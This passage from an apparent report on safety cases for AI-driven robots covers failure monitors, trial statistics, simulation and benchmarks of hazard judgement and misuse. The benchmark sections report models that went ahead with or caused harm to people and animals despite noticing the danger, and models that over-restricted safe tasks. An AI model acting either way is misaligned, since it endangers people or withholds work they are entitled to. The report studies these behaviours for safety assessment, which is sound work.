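The guarantee covers only false alarms. A monitor that outputs random numbers would also meet it, while missing nearly every failure. To set a limit on misses, engineers need a sample of failures. Podolinsky and colleagues used one to set limits on false alarms and misses together. Their method gives no threshold when it finds none that satisfies both limits, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 test set-ups, depending on the target. This is useful for a safety case because the maker learns before delivery that the monitor is not good enough.

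The ranking argument also fails if new runs differ from the calibration runs. If the warehouse switches to dimmer lamps, every scene may look slightly unfamiliar, and far more than one successful run in 20 may cross the threshold. Conversely, a new kind of failure may produce scores too low to cross it.

In experiments, runtime monitors often missed their targets. FIPER's threshold was meant to guarantee false-alarm rates between 1% and 10%, but the actual rate was 16%, probably because the tests included successful runs under changed conditions. *SAFE* and *FailureSpot* (2026) set their detectors' thresholds on familiar tasks and then test them on new ones, so the condition behind the guarantee no longer holds. The *SAFE* detector raised more false alarms than its target allowed in three of five benchmarks. In Podolinsky and colleagues' tests, a standard conformal threshold met its target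 in at most 21% of set-ups with unseen tasks. Their own method did so in 40% to 86% of the set-ups for which it gave a threshold.

Calibration runs for the warehouse robot should use the same aisles, totes and lighting that it will work with, and the owner should recalibrate after any of these change. A conformal guarantee is much less useful for a household robot, which meets new situations every day.

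### When false alarms cause more harm than they prevent

A 5% false-alarm target is less strict than it sounds because it applies to each run. At that rate, a robot that makes 40 trips an hour with its totes would average two false alarms an hour. If each alarm triggers a stop, each false alarm adds some risk of a fall.

In an illustrative case, a policy causes 0.01 dangerous situations an hour, and a runtime monitor catches 95% of them, leaving 0.0005 an hour. The monitor also raises two false alarms an hour, each with a 0.1% chance of making the robot fall, which adds 0.002 falls an hour. If a fall is about as serious as one of the policy's dangerous situations, the monitor cuts the total risk by a factor of four, from 0.01 to 0.0025 an hour, and its false alarms account for 80% of the remaining risk.

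| Illustrative case | Missed dangerous situations per hour | Falls from false alarms per hour | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Catches 95%, two false alarms an hour | 0.0005 | 0.002 | 0.0025 |
| Catches 99%, four false alarms an hour | 0.0001 | 0.004 | 0.0041 |
| Catches 90%, one false alarm an hour | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Policy ten times safer, no monitor | 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 |
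| Policy ten times safer, catches 95%, two false alarms an hour | 0.00005 | 0.002 | 0.00205 |

The more sensitive monitor is worse here than the less sensitive one. A maker who improves the policy but keeps the old monitor can also face twice the risk they would have with no monitor. Makers therefore need to recheck the threshold whenever the policy changes, even if the change is an improvement.

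Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured a similar effect in time and resets instead of injuries. They saved the simulator's state at regular points and replayed each run from there with different responses, more than 128,000 times in total. With two strong policies, even an ideal detector that recognised every failure immediately could raise false alarms in only 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs before needless resets wasted more effort than the early stops saved. Of the real monitors, a simple one with a target of 5% raised false alarms in about 7% of successful runs, and one modelled on *SAFE* did so in 26.5%. No monitor was clearly better than letting these two policies run without one. With a deliberately weakened policy that failed in 34% of its runs, the *SAFE*-style monitor did save effort.

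A gentler response makes false alarms less disruptive. In the same tests, replacing a full reset with a short recovery movement cut the monitors' net penalty by a factor of 3 to 13. The warehouse humanoid could slow to 0.35 m/s when its monitor raises an alarm and stop only if a second, independent sign of danger appears. If slowing down carries a tenth of the fall risk of stopping, the two false alarms an hour add 0.0002 falls instead of 0.002. The maker would have to check that slowing down is enough to prevent the harm.

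In the first example, staff would see about 210 false alarms for every real one, and they might soon ignore the alarm or ask for it to be turned off.

### Evidence a safety case would need

The maker has to measure how often the monitor misses dangerous situations in the operating domain. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor catches at least 95% of them, the maker needs it to catch 59 out of 59. At one dangerous situation every 100 hours, that takes about 5,900 hours of operation. A fleet of 20 robots working 4,000 hours a year each would accumulate those hours in about four weeks, but this would put workers in danger. Most of the 59 situations will have to come from staged tests with dummies, or from a simulator that the maker has checked against real stops. Each situation should count once. PRISM's 94.1% is a share of moments, so it has the same weakness as a person detector's frame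 score.

The monitor should also be independent of the policy. Several of the detectors use the policy's internal features, so they run fast and need little computing, but they rely on the policy's own perception of the world. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) combined such features with a check on whether successive plans agree, and tested this method on six real tasks. The method added only 1% to 2% to the computing time, but it can miss a policy that is confidently wrong, for example one that ignores an instruction while moving smoothly through a familiar scene. Seligmann and colleagues warn against relying on it alone for safety around people.

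A policy that mistakes a crouching worker for a carton may do so with high confidence. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of ordinary failures but only half of confident ones, and a tenth of all failures are confident. It would miss 9.5% of all failures, nearly twice the 5% that a test on ordinary failures alone would show. A monitor with its own sensor would be more convincing, provided the maker measures how often the monitor and the policy fail together.

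Finally, the alarm has to leave enough time to act. The studies mostly report timing as a share of the run, not as the number of seconds left before someone gets hurt. The stop in the Siemens work cell could take up to 1.27 s. If the monitor produces a new score every 0.4 s, as in the simulated tests by Podolinsky and colleagues, the danger must be recognisable about 1.7 s ahead.

Sometimes no alarm could come early enough to prevent a failure. In the *RESCUE* tests, one VLA had 66 failed runs. Only 14 of them contained a saved state from which the policy had at least an even chance of succeeding if it carried on. Allowing a scripted recovery movement raised this number to 34. The usefulness of a warning therefore depends on what the robot can still do, so the maker should test the monitor together with the robot's response to it.

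Until this evidence exists, the maker can run the monitor without claiming any benefit from it in the safety case. Ding and colleagues treat the lidar-based obstacle stop on the G1 in the Siemens work cell this way, because they have not established its reliability or independence. The maker must still count the falls that may result when false alarms stop the robot. With the illustrative figures, the safety case would have to state a risk of 0.012 an hour, which is higher than for the same robot without the monitor.

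## Trials and simulation of learned robot behaviour

A maker can also test a policy directly by having the robot do its job many times and counting what goes wrong. Trials exercise the whole robot, so they can expose hazards that nobody listed. But harmful events should be rare, and showing that they are takes a great many trials.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose every trial has the same probability p of a harmful event, and the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a harmful event is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

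p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The last column below treats each trial as one encounter with a worker and assumes 200 encounters per shift.

| Clean trials | 95% upper limit | Harmful events this would still allow |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 52 per shift |
| 50 | 5.8% | 12 per shift |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2 per shift |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | One in 5 shifts |
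| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | One in 5,000 shifts |

A robot worse than the limit would have produced such a clean record less than 5% of the time. This does not mean that the tested robot has a 95% chance of being safe.

If dangerous events occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability of T hours without one is e^(−λT), so the 95% upper confidence limit on λ after T clean hours is about 3/T. To support a claim of at most one dangerous event per million hours, the maker therefore needs about three million clean hours. A fleet of 20 robots, each working 4,000 hours a year, would take 37.5 years to accumulate them. A single event during that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. A robot that only just met the target would fail the three-million-hour test 95% of the time. A robot would have to be about 28 times safer than the target to have a 90% chance of passing.

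These figures hold only if the trials resemble the robot's work and differ from each other as much as real encounters do. If the robot walks past the same dummy in the same spot 3,000 times, the maker has learned mostly about that one encounter. The count also starts again when a software update changes the policy, unless the maker can show that the change does not matter.

### Failed tasks and harmful events

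Most robot studies count a trial as a failure if the robot does not finish its task. A safety case needs a separate count of harmful events.

In an invented example, a humanoid makes 1,000 trips and delivers 960 totes. It hits someone on three of the successful trips and one of the failed trips. Its success rate is 96% and its rate of harmful contact is 0.4%, with a 95% upper confidence limit of about 0.9%. Making the robot walk faster might raise both rates.

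Published success rates can leave unclear whether a policy failed a task or was stopped because it risked causing damage. In *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), evaluators could stop any trial that risked damaging the robot or nearby objects, and scored it as a failure. They stopped testing one policy on putting a cup in a drawer after one trial, and another on emptying a microwave after nine. They also counted the rest of the 25 trials planned for each as failures, so both policies scored 0%. A third policy also scored 0% at stacking cups, but evaluators let it use all 25 trials. A safety assessor would want to know why the evaluators intervened, which the success rate does not show.

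The maker should define harmful events before the trials begin. In the warehouse, these could include any contact with a dummy above the force limit, any fall within the robot's height of a person, and any dropped tote that could hit a foot. The maker should count near misses separately, because they are more common and can reveal a problem sooner.

### Blinded trials and early stopping

People who test their own robot may reset the scene slightly more favourably for the version they prefer. Toyota Research Institute's LBM team (2025) took unusual care to prevent this in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*. The team compared large behavior models, which are policies trained on many tasks, with policies trained on one task each. It ran 1,800 real trials and more than 47,000 simulated ones, using two robot arms at a table.

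Evaluators did not know which policy they were running. For each starting arrangement they ran every policy once, in random order, so that a change in the light or a worn gripper would not favour one of them. They used an image of the intended arrangement, laid over the live camera view, to help put each object back in place. Each policy had 50 real trials per task and condition. If a policy succeeds in 25 of 50 trials, the 95% interval for its true success rate is about 36% to 64%. With 100 successes in 200 simulated trials, the interval is 43% to 57%. The team warns that many robotics papers may be measuring noise because they use too few trials.

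Other reviewers checked about 27% of the scored trials and disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.3% of them. That level of disagreement is tolerable when success rates are near 50%. But if scorers made errors at that rate in 3,000 safety trials, about 69 verdicts would be wrong, while a harm rate of 0.1% would produce only about three harmful trials. Force sensors and motion tracking are therefore a better way to judge harm than an observer with a checklist.

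Testers would like to stop as soon as the answer is clear, but doing so with an ordinary statistical test raises the error rate. Someone who checks at five evenly spaced points, using a 5% threshold each time, has about a 14% chance of declaring a difference that does not exist. Sequential tests set stricter thresholds that keep the total error below 5% whenever the testers stop. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) develops one for comparing robot policies, and the Toyota team also used a sequential test. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the approach to scores that give partial credit. With a limit of 1,000 trials per comparison, its tests reached a decision well before the limit, on average.

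The same idea works for safety. Suppose a harm rate of 0.1% per trial is acceptable at this stage and 1% is not. The maker starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it by 0.999/0.99 after each clean trial and by 0.001/0.01 after each harmful event. If the maker accepts the robot only when the score reaches 20, a robot with a harm rate of 1% or more has at most a 5% chance of acceptance. Reaching 20 takes 332 clean trials, and each harmful event adds about 255. A fixed plan with the same 5% limit needs only 299 clean trials, but it fails if a single harmful event occurs. If the maker starts the 299 trials again after an event, the 5% limit no longer holds.

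### New objects, places and robots

Success rates fell on most tasks when the Toyota team changed the conditions. In simulation, the team altered lighting, camera positions, colours and textures. With real robots, it used new versions of the objects, added clutter or moved the task to another workstation. Models trained on many tasks and then fine-tuned on one performed better under the changed conditions than policies trained on that task alone. In simulation, they were significantly better on 3 of 16 familiar tasks under ordinary conditions and on 10 of 16 under changed ones.

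Two larger projects moved the trials out of a single laboratory. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven institutions chose their own scenes and tasks and ran two anonymous policies one after the other on the same type of robot arm. This produced 612 comparisons and a ranking of seven policies. The ranking was closer to the one from exhaustive testing than a ranking from a conventional test at one site would have been. A ranking helps a buyer choose between policies, but the highest-ranked policy may still be unsafe.

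Nguyen and colleagues ran 5,699 such comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices and factories, between September and October 2026. They tested five VLAs and three general AI agents, among them GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The agents were competitive with the VLAs, but no system completed more than 13% of the tasks in any category. Overall success fell from 30.7% on tasks that people rated easy to 0.4% on the hardest, though the mix of robots and tasks may explain part of the drop.

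In a second set of tests, they fine-tuned each VLA on 100 demonstrations of every task and ran 25 trials per task. In the task most like the warehouse job, a Unitree G1 had to pick up a light, empty box from the floor, carry it a metre or two and put it on a table. None of the five policies succeeded in any trial, and the best completed fewer than two of the seven steps on average. Failing all 25 trials puts each policy's true success rate below 11%, by the same formula as before. The result does not apply to every humanoid, since commercial ones already move totes. But it suggests that a general-purpose policy needs far more than 100 demonstrations before anyone tests it near workers.

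Results from one setting were a poor guide to another:

| Model | Result in one setting | Result in another |
|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VLA v2, single arm | Opened a drawer in 25 of 25 trials | Put a marker in a holder in 0 of 25 |
| π0.5 | 94% average success on a two-armed robot | 0% on the G1 |
| GR00T N1.7 | Stacked bowls in 24 of 25 trials with a small arm | Stacked cups in 0 of 25 with two arms |
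| Toyota's fine-tuned model, turning a cup over in simulation | Never moved in 89 of 200 ordinary trials | Did not freeze like this when lighting and textures changed |

The last row is the most awkward for a safety case because a learned policy may fail in the ordinary scene and work in the altered one. Engineers therefore can't rely on the assumption, which they often make, that a system that passes a hard test will pass an easier one.

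### Correcting simulation with real trials

Simulated trials are cheap and injure nobody, but their results may be wrong. The Toyota team found two tasks on which every policy did better in reality than in simulation. For one task, turning a mug upright, the simulator's time limit was probably too short. For the other, moving a kiwi fruit, the reason was unclear. Simulators therefore do not always overestimate performance, and a fixed safety margin will not correct their errors.

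Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, instead measure the error. They run some trials twice, once with the real robot and once in a matching simulated scene, and then run many more in simulation alone. Their estimate of real performance is

average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the paired trials.

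If the simulator averages 0.78 overall, and in the paired trials the robot scored 0.70 and the simulator 0.80, the estimate for the real robot is 0.78 − 0.10 = 0.68. The confidence interval accounts for how much the gap varies between pairs.

The tests used about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and trials were scored from 0 to 1 with partial credit. In the first test, real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. With 60 pairs of real and simulated trials, adding 700 simulations narrowed the 90% interval from 0.187 to 0.16, which reduced the number of real trials needed for that precision by just over 25%. At a correlation of 0.59, the reduction was just over 20%. In a third test, the correlation was about −0.05, and simulation did not reduce the number of real trials needed.

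The second and third tests used the same policy, robot and simulator, and differed only in that the second included a starting position from which the robot did badly. Simulation distinguished the hard position from the easy ones, but it did not predict which trials would go wrong among the easy ones. A maker therefore cannot validate a simulator once and then rely on it in all conditions. Running more simulations also stops helping beyond a certain point, because variation in the gap between real and simulated results limits how narrow the interval can get.

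The real harm rate cannot exceed the simulated harm rate plus the rate of harmful events that the simulator misses. Bounding the second rate requires paired trials, so the number of pairs limits how low a harm rate the maker can support, however many simulations it runs. By the zero-failure formula, a simulator that misses no harmful event in 60 pairs could still miss harm in up to 4.9% of trials. Supporting a limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000 pairs with no missed event.

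A learned world model is a newer kind of simulator that predicts video of what will happen after each robot action. It can create a scene from a photograph or a sentence, whereas engineers have to build a physics simulation by hand. But Badithela and colleagues warn that these models can show events that would not happen and still predict real dynamics poorly. They call for paired trials to measure how well the predictions match reality. Sinha and colleagues observe that most robot data collection focuses on successful demonstrations. Such data contains few examples of totes slipping from a gripper, so a world model trained mainly on it may show the robot holding a tote that would really fall. Until paired trials cover accidents, a safety case should use world models to suggest tests and not to estimate harm.

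### Searching for rare failures

A simulator can find a real weakness even if its failure rates are wrong. Hodge and colleagues cite evidence that even crude simulation can reveal bugs in a robot's navigation. When a scenario comes close to failure, their scenario generator creates variations on it; otherwise, it tries something new. It then groups the failures by their scores and descriptions to identify what triggered them. In the warehouse, one group might contain failures in which a worker crouches beside a stack of cartons while the robot turns with a full tote. Engineers can stage that scene with a dummy, fix the problem if it is real, and add the result to the safety case.

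Such a search deliberately picks difficult scenes, so its failure rate can't be taken as the failure rate at work. Suppose dim aisles with heavy totes make up 1% of the robot's work but half of 1,000 tests. The robot fails in 10 of those 500 tests and in none of the other 500, a raw failure rate of 1%. Weighting each half by its share of real work gives an estimated failure rate at work of 0.01 × 2% = 0.02%. But with no failures in 500 ordinary scenes, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate there is still about 0.6%. Most of the remaining uncertainty is therefore about ordinary scenes, which make up 99% of the work but only half of the tests.

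Engineers can estimate the probability of a rare accident by dividing the path to it into stages and multiplying the probabilities of each stage. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) lists this among methods for testing software agents, and it also suits a robot simulator that can save and restart a scene. For example, the robot comes within a metre of a worker in 5% of 1,000 simulated encounters. Engineers restart 1,000 runs from those close moments, and 5% of them get within half a metre. They restart another 1,000 from there, and 5% end in contact. The estimated probability of contact is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. If they had run 3,000 ordinary simulations instead, they would have had a 69% chance of seeing no contact. The estimate applies to the simulator, so any errors in the simulator affect it.

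### A test matrix for the warehouse

The warehouse trials need to vary at least four things. The values here come from the robot's operating domain and its hazard log:

- **Task:** pick up a tote from a low shelf, carry it along the aisle, turn at the end, put it down.
- **People:** nobody, someone walking toward the robot, someone standing at a shelf, someone crouching, someone stepping out from behind a rack.
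- **Floor:** smooth concrete, worn concrete, dusty concrete.
- **Lighting:** bright, the lowest permitted level, glare from an open loading door.

That makes 4 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 180 combinations. Showing a harm rate below 5% in each combination takes 59 harm-free trials, or 10,620 in total. For a harm rate below 1%, the total is 53,820.

With 3,000 trials, the maker has to choose between testing more combinations and being more certain about each one. Spreading the trials evenly across all 180 combinations gives each about 17 trials and an upper limit of 16% on its rate of harm. A combination in which the robot harms someone one time in ten would have a 17% chance of causing no harm in its trials. Alternatively, 20 well-chosen combinations can include every pair of values, such as a crouching person with glare, or dust with a turn. Each would get 150 trials and an upper limit of 2%, but the other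 160 combinations would get none. The trials could then completely miss a hazard that needs three conditions at once.

A mixture of physical trials and simulation seems best. This plan's 3,000 trials take 250 hours at five minutes each. Dummies replace people wherever the robot might hit someone.

| Group of trials | Conditions | Trials | 95% upper limit if no harm occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Tasks, people, floors and lighting in the proportions recorded in these aisles | 1,500 | 0.2% |
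| Every pair of values | 20 combinations, 30 trials each | 600 | 0.5% |
| People who are hard to see | Crouching or stepping out, in grey overalls, in the lowest light or glare | 450 | 0.7% |
| Forced stops | Each phase of the stride, with a 10 kg tote, on all three floors | 300 | 1.0% |
| Leaving the operating domain | Wet patch, failed lamp, visitor, overloaded tote | 150 | 2.0% |

Each limit applies to the mix of conditions within its group. In the second group, a single combination of conditions with 30 trials and no failures has an upper limit of 9.5% on its failure rate. Trials with harmful instructions need a separate design.

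The first group depends on an accurate record of the work, which reliability engineers call an operational profile. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2022) bases its estimates on this profile, because how often software fails depends on how people use it. The 0.2% figure holds only while the work still matches the profile.

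The maker should quote 0.2% for ordinary work, not the 0.1% it would get by pooling all 3,000 trials. Pooling is risky because it assumes that the other groups are harder than ordinary work, and Toyota's frozen robot failed in the ordinary scenes. At 200 encounters per shift, 0.2% still allows a harmful event every two and a half shifts. The maker can therefore use the trials to reject a bad policy, but not to justify removing the speed limit or the independent stop. Operating hours can tighten the figure later.

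### When results carry over to untested tasks

Some results apply beyond the trials because they have a physical explanation. If the robot's stopping distance rises smoothly as the load goes from 0 to 5 to 10 kg, a claim about 8 kg is reasonable. Such claims, and the bench measurements of contact force, also apply to a new task that stays within the tested speeds, loads and postures. Guesses about which conditions are safer can still be wrong. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the stop monitor became less reliable on a floor with more grip.

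Random sampling also allows results to be extended to people who were not tested. If the maker picks 60 workers at random from those who use the aisles, it can draw conclusions about the workers who were not picked. It cannot do the same for aisles in another building, because they had no chance of selection. Nguyen and colleagues checked how much site selection matters by randomly splitting their sites into two halves. About 85% of the pairwise rankings of systems matched between the halves for two types of robot, but only 59% matched for a third.

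There is little evidence that a policy's trial results carry over to a different robot. Across the four robots in the fine-tuning tests, agreement between the policy rankings was 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Results may not carry over to a retrained policy either, because the Toyota team's intervals describe one trained copy of each policy and not what another training run would produce. After the main trials, the team discovered that a coding error had scaled some training data wrongly. A smaller simulated test showed that the error had little effect under ordinary conditions, but the corrected model did better when conditions changed. If a maker corrects such an error after the trials and delivers the new policy without repeating them, the policy it sells is untested.

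New tasks are the hardest case because extra trials of old tasks barely help. Suppose a household robot completes 150 trials of each of 20 chores without harm. That is 3,000 clean trials, but the sample size for a claim about other chores is only 20. Even if the maker drew the chores at random from a list of everything owners might ask for, up to 14% of the chores on the list could be dangerous. Testing 300 chores ten times each would take the same number of trials and lower this limit to 1%, if ten trials are enough to expose a dangerous chore. However, no such list exists for a home, because owners can invent new chores at any time. The warehouse robot avoids this problem by declining every task outside its operating domain.

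## Tests of judgement and resistance to misuse

A household robot could carry a bowl of peanuts across a room without spilling any and serve it to someone with a peanut allergy. A trial that counts completed chores would record this semantic hazard as a success. The warehouse has fewer such hazards, but a worker might tell the humanoid to leave a tote in front of a fire exit or to carry a leaking one.

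Researchers test judgement by putting a model in situations where it should refuse, ask a question or do the job differently. In some tests the model only answers questions, while in others it controls a robot.

### Questions drawn from injury reports

The AI laboratory Google DeepMind published the first ASIMOV benchmark in 2025. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) presented the second version later that year in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* They started from reports from about 100 US hospital emergency departments. One language model turned each report into a short scenario with a possible action, and another criticised the drafts. In one scenario, a three-year-old has put one of a grandmother's pills in their mouth. The model being tested has to name the likely injury, rate its severity and judge whether alerting the grandmother would reduce the risk.

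The benchmark has 319 text scenarios, 287 generated videos, and 164 images with written limits on what the robot may do. In September 2025, the three leading models identified the likely injury in an average of 92.3% of the text scenarios, but the best score for judging the effect of an action was 74%. Accuracy was lower on video than on text, by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. Newer models have since replaced all three.

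ASIMOV-Agentic followed in July 2026. It tests models that plan a task and leave the movements to a VLA. According to Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, it measures whether such a model refuses unsafe commands, recognises impossible tasks and asks for human help when unsure. The launch announcements give no scores for it and refer readers to a separate technical report. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, write that Google's new planning model halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed once the area was clear, but they give no failure rate. *ARC* (2026) objects that testing a model's behaviour does not establish what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

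*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports detailed scores for 2026 models on 1,632 tasks, which use single images or short sequences from generated video. The model must choose one of six responses: proceed, refuse, ask, proceed with precautions, recover from a failure, or call a person. It must also give the right reason and a workable next step. Claude Opus 5.5 got everything right in 56.1% of the single-image tasks and 61.5% of the sequences, and GPT-6 Astra in 55.8% and 57.2%.

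Most of Opus 5.5's errors were not dangerous. It never agreed to a harmful goal, and in less than 5% of cases it went ahead when it should have intervened. But it restricted 49% of the single-image tasks and 42% of the sequences that were safe to carry out as requested. The scoring is lenient in one respect, because a response can pass with half of the required precautions missing.

### Recognising a danger and acting on it

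Tests in simulated households show what a model does when it has control. In *SafeAgentBench* (2024), the most cautious of nine systems refused only 10% of hazardous tasks, and five refused none. *SafeMind* (2025) reports that a planner using GPT-4o refused 37.0% of that benchmark's hazardous tasks when the instructions were detailed, but 13.3% when they were abstract. In both SafeAgentBench and AGENTSAFE, a similar benchmark, the instruction states the harm, whereas real household hazards can often be detected only by observing the room.

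Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Jump In*, tested how AI models judge hidden hazards and how they act when faced with them. Their benchmark has 91 hazardous scenes and 12 harmless ones for a simulated robot arm. In one hazardous scene, the instruction is to close a microwave, but a cat is in the path of the door. None of the hazardous tasks can be finished safely, so the robot should not carry them out. Twelve general AI models controlled the arm through simple commands such as "pick" and "place". In a separate test, the same models saw each scene and answered yes or no to whether the instruction posed a safety risk.

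| Model | Called the instruction risky | Refused when in control | Failed for other reasons | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 4.0% | 23.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 1.8% | 26.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 4.0% | 39.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 92.7% | 24.9% | 28.2% | 46.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 23.8% | 63.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.5% | 8.4% | 22.0% | 69.6% |
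| Qwen3-VL-235B | 92.7% | 3.3% | 93.8% | 2.9% |

Qwen3-VL-235B caused the least harm only because it could rarely do the tasks. GPT-6 Astra identified the danger to a cat when asked, but when controlling a robot arm, it produced a plan to avoid the cat and still hit it. Across all twelve models, harm occurred in 49.7% of runs when only the image showed the hazard and in 25.2% when the original instruction stated it.

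Chang and colleagues also examined the comments the models wrote as they worked. In 48.7% of the harmful runs, the model never mentioned the hazard or whoever was at risk. In another 16.3%, it mentioned a danger but went ahead anyway. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, placed medicine next to a baby while avoiding contact with the baby.

The scores for recognising risk probably overstate the models' judgement. The yes-or-no question covered only hazardous instructions, so a model that called everything risky would have scored 100%. The question also prompted the model to look for danger, whereas the instructions for controlling the arm did not mention safety. Adding a reminder that the people and animals in the images were living beings reduced harm from 37.4% to 30.4%, which is useful but leaves most of the problem. A safety case should therefore rely on the robot's actions rather than its model's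 answers.

The eight VLAs in the same scenes showed almost no judgement. Only one ever stayed still, in 4.4% of hazardous runs, and it could not complete any of the harmless tasks. The VLA π0.5 caused harm in 19.0% of hazardous runs. After further training on harmless demonstrations, it became better at the tasks but caused harm in 34.6% of hazardous runs. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) examines a related weakness, in which policies start tasks after empty, nonsensical or infeasible instructions. An interlock that blocks movement without a checked command would stop a robot from acting on empty instructions.

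### Written rules and refusal training

Developers can give a model a constitution, a set of written rules that it should apply to every instruction. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes ways to generate such rules automatically, adapt them to a site and amend them when they lead to bad answers. For example, a rule against handing over sharp objects would stop a robot from passing scissors to an adult, so an amendment might allow it to pass them closed and handle first. Amending the rules this way can bring a model's answers closer to human judgements on the first ASIMOV benchmark.

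An assessor can read and criticise a constitution more easily than a network's weights, but the model may not follow it. In the image part of the second ASIMOV benchmark, models received explicit rules, such as a ban on lifting anything over 20 kg, and had to point to objects that complied. They broke the rules in 38.6% to 75% of cases, depending on the model. Jindal and colleagues then trained a Google robotics model on 200 similar examples with step-by-step reasoning. After training, it broke the rules less often than any of the major models, with no significant loss of pointing accuracy.

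Safety training can also change the VLA itself. SafeVLA, an early example, trains a policy under explicit safety constraints, but these mainly concern how the robot moves. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead trains policies to refuse unsafe tasks. It uses pairs of tasks that require the same movements but differ in meaning, such as handing a baby a toy or a knife. In the training examples for the unsafe version, the arm approaches and then returns to its starting position. The table shows the share of tasks the robot completed before and after this training.

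| Policy | Safe tasks, before → after | Unsafe tasks, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter, simulation | 25% → 26% | 22% → 1% |
| π0, simulation | 36% → 36% | 33% → 4% |
| π0, real arm | 46.0% → 47.4% | 39.6% → 0.4% |

On the real arm, with a soft mannequin in place of the baby, harmful completions fell from 198 to 2 in 500 trials. In simulation, Chen and colleagues also counted runs in which π0 nearly completed the harmful act, and these fell from 61% to 6%. So the policy had mostly stopped attempting the unsafe tasks, rather than just failing at the last step.

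This is the best evidence so far that training can teach a VLA to refuse, but it covers only a few kinds of task, and the refusal examples came from the same scenario generator as the tests. The remaining failures in simulation were concentrated in pairs whose safe and unsafe versions looked alike. Safety training may also transfer poorly. Chang and colleagues tested a version of π0.5 that had been trained for safety on a different benchmark. It never refused, and it caused harm in 20.9% of hazardous runs.

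Safety training can make a robot too cautious. When Cui and colleagues trained a small model on 40,000 safety examples, the share of harmful goals it accepted in single images fell from 18% to zero, but the share of safe sequences it restricted rose from 47.4% to 71.9%. It also called for human help in 55.6% of the situations it could have recovered from, up from 7.1%.

A separate model can check commands instead, which avoids retraining the policy. Chen and colleagues tried one that caught an average of 77% of unsafe tasks across seven kinds of hazard and wrongly blocked 10% of safe ones. It caught every fire hazard but blocked a third of the safe tasks in that group, and it missed every risk to property.

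### Deliberate misuse

Researchers have made language-driven robots, including some already on the market, accept harmful instructions. Commercial robots have also had conventional security flaws. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 500 papers on attacks and defences and warns that attacks on such systems can cause physical harm. Sinha and colleagues point out that attackers range from bored, curious users to people who intend to hurt someone.

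A refusal rate is weak evidence against someone who keeps trying. If a robot refuses 99% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. A weakness in one robot is probably also present in every other robot that runs the same model. The safety case therefore needs security evidence of several kinds:

- **Access:** tests showing that only authorised people and systems can give the robot orders or change its software.
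- **Origin:** records of where the model, its training data and its updates came from, because a policy can inherit hidden weaknesses from the model it was built on.
- **Independent testing:** a report from outside specialists who tried to misuse the complete robot, with a retest after significant updates.
- **Containment:** a demonstration that the speed limit and the stop still work if an attacker controls the main computer.
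- **Response:** a way for outsiders to report flaws, a deadline for fixing them, and a rule for when to take robots out of service.

Containment deserves the most effort because it does not depend on finding every flaw. It also requires the security and functional safety teams to work together. Feng and colleagues warn that separate assessments can overlook risks from interactions between software, sensors and motors.

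Because the humanoid only moves totes, the warehouse owner could also choose a simpler option and have it accept only a fixed set of orders from the warehouse computer, ignoring spoken requests. This would remove most opportunities to talk it into something harmful, although it could still pick up a leaking tote.

Ordinary requests need as much attention as hostile ones. When Chang and colleagues reworded their instructions to hide the danger or give an innocent reason for the task, the harm rate stayed between 35% and 41%, compared with 37.5% for the plain wording.

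### What a benchmark score can support

A benchmark score gives the chance of a bad response once a hazard is present, but a safety claim also depends on how often hazards arise. Suppose a household robot receives 50 instructions a day and creates a dangerous situation in 24% of those that involve a hazard, hidden or stated, a rate close to the best result among the capable models in the table. If one instruction in 500 involves a hazard, the robot creates a dangerous situation about every six weeks, and if one in 50,000 does, about once in 11 years. The benchmarks do not measure how often instructions involve a hazard.

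They also cover only some of the many rare hazards. Chang and colleagues began with 57 kinds of hazard from safety standards and insurance surveys and kept 17. They dropped some because a robot arm could not cause them, and others, such as gas leaks, because the simulator could not represent them. Hospital reports cover a broader range, but the injuries they describe happened when there were very few household robots. Jindal and colleagues also rebalanced the types of injury, so their average score does not reflect how often each type occurs.

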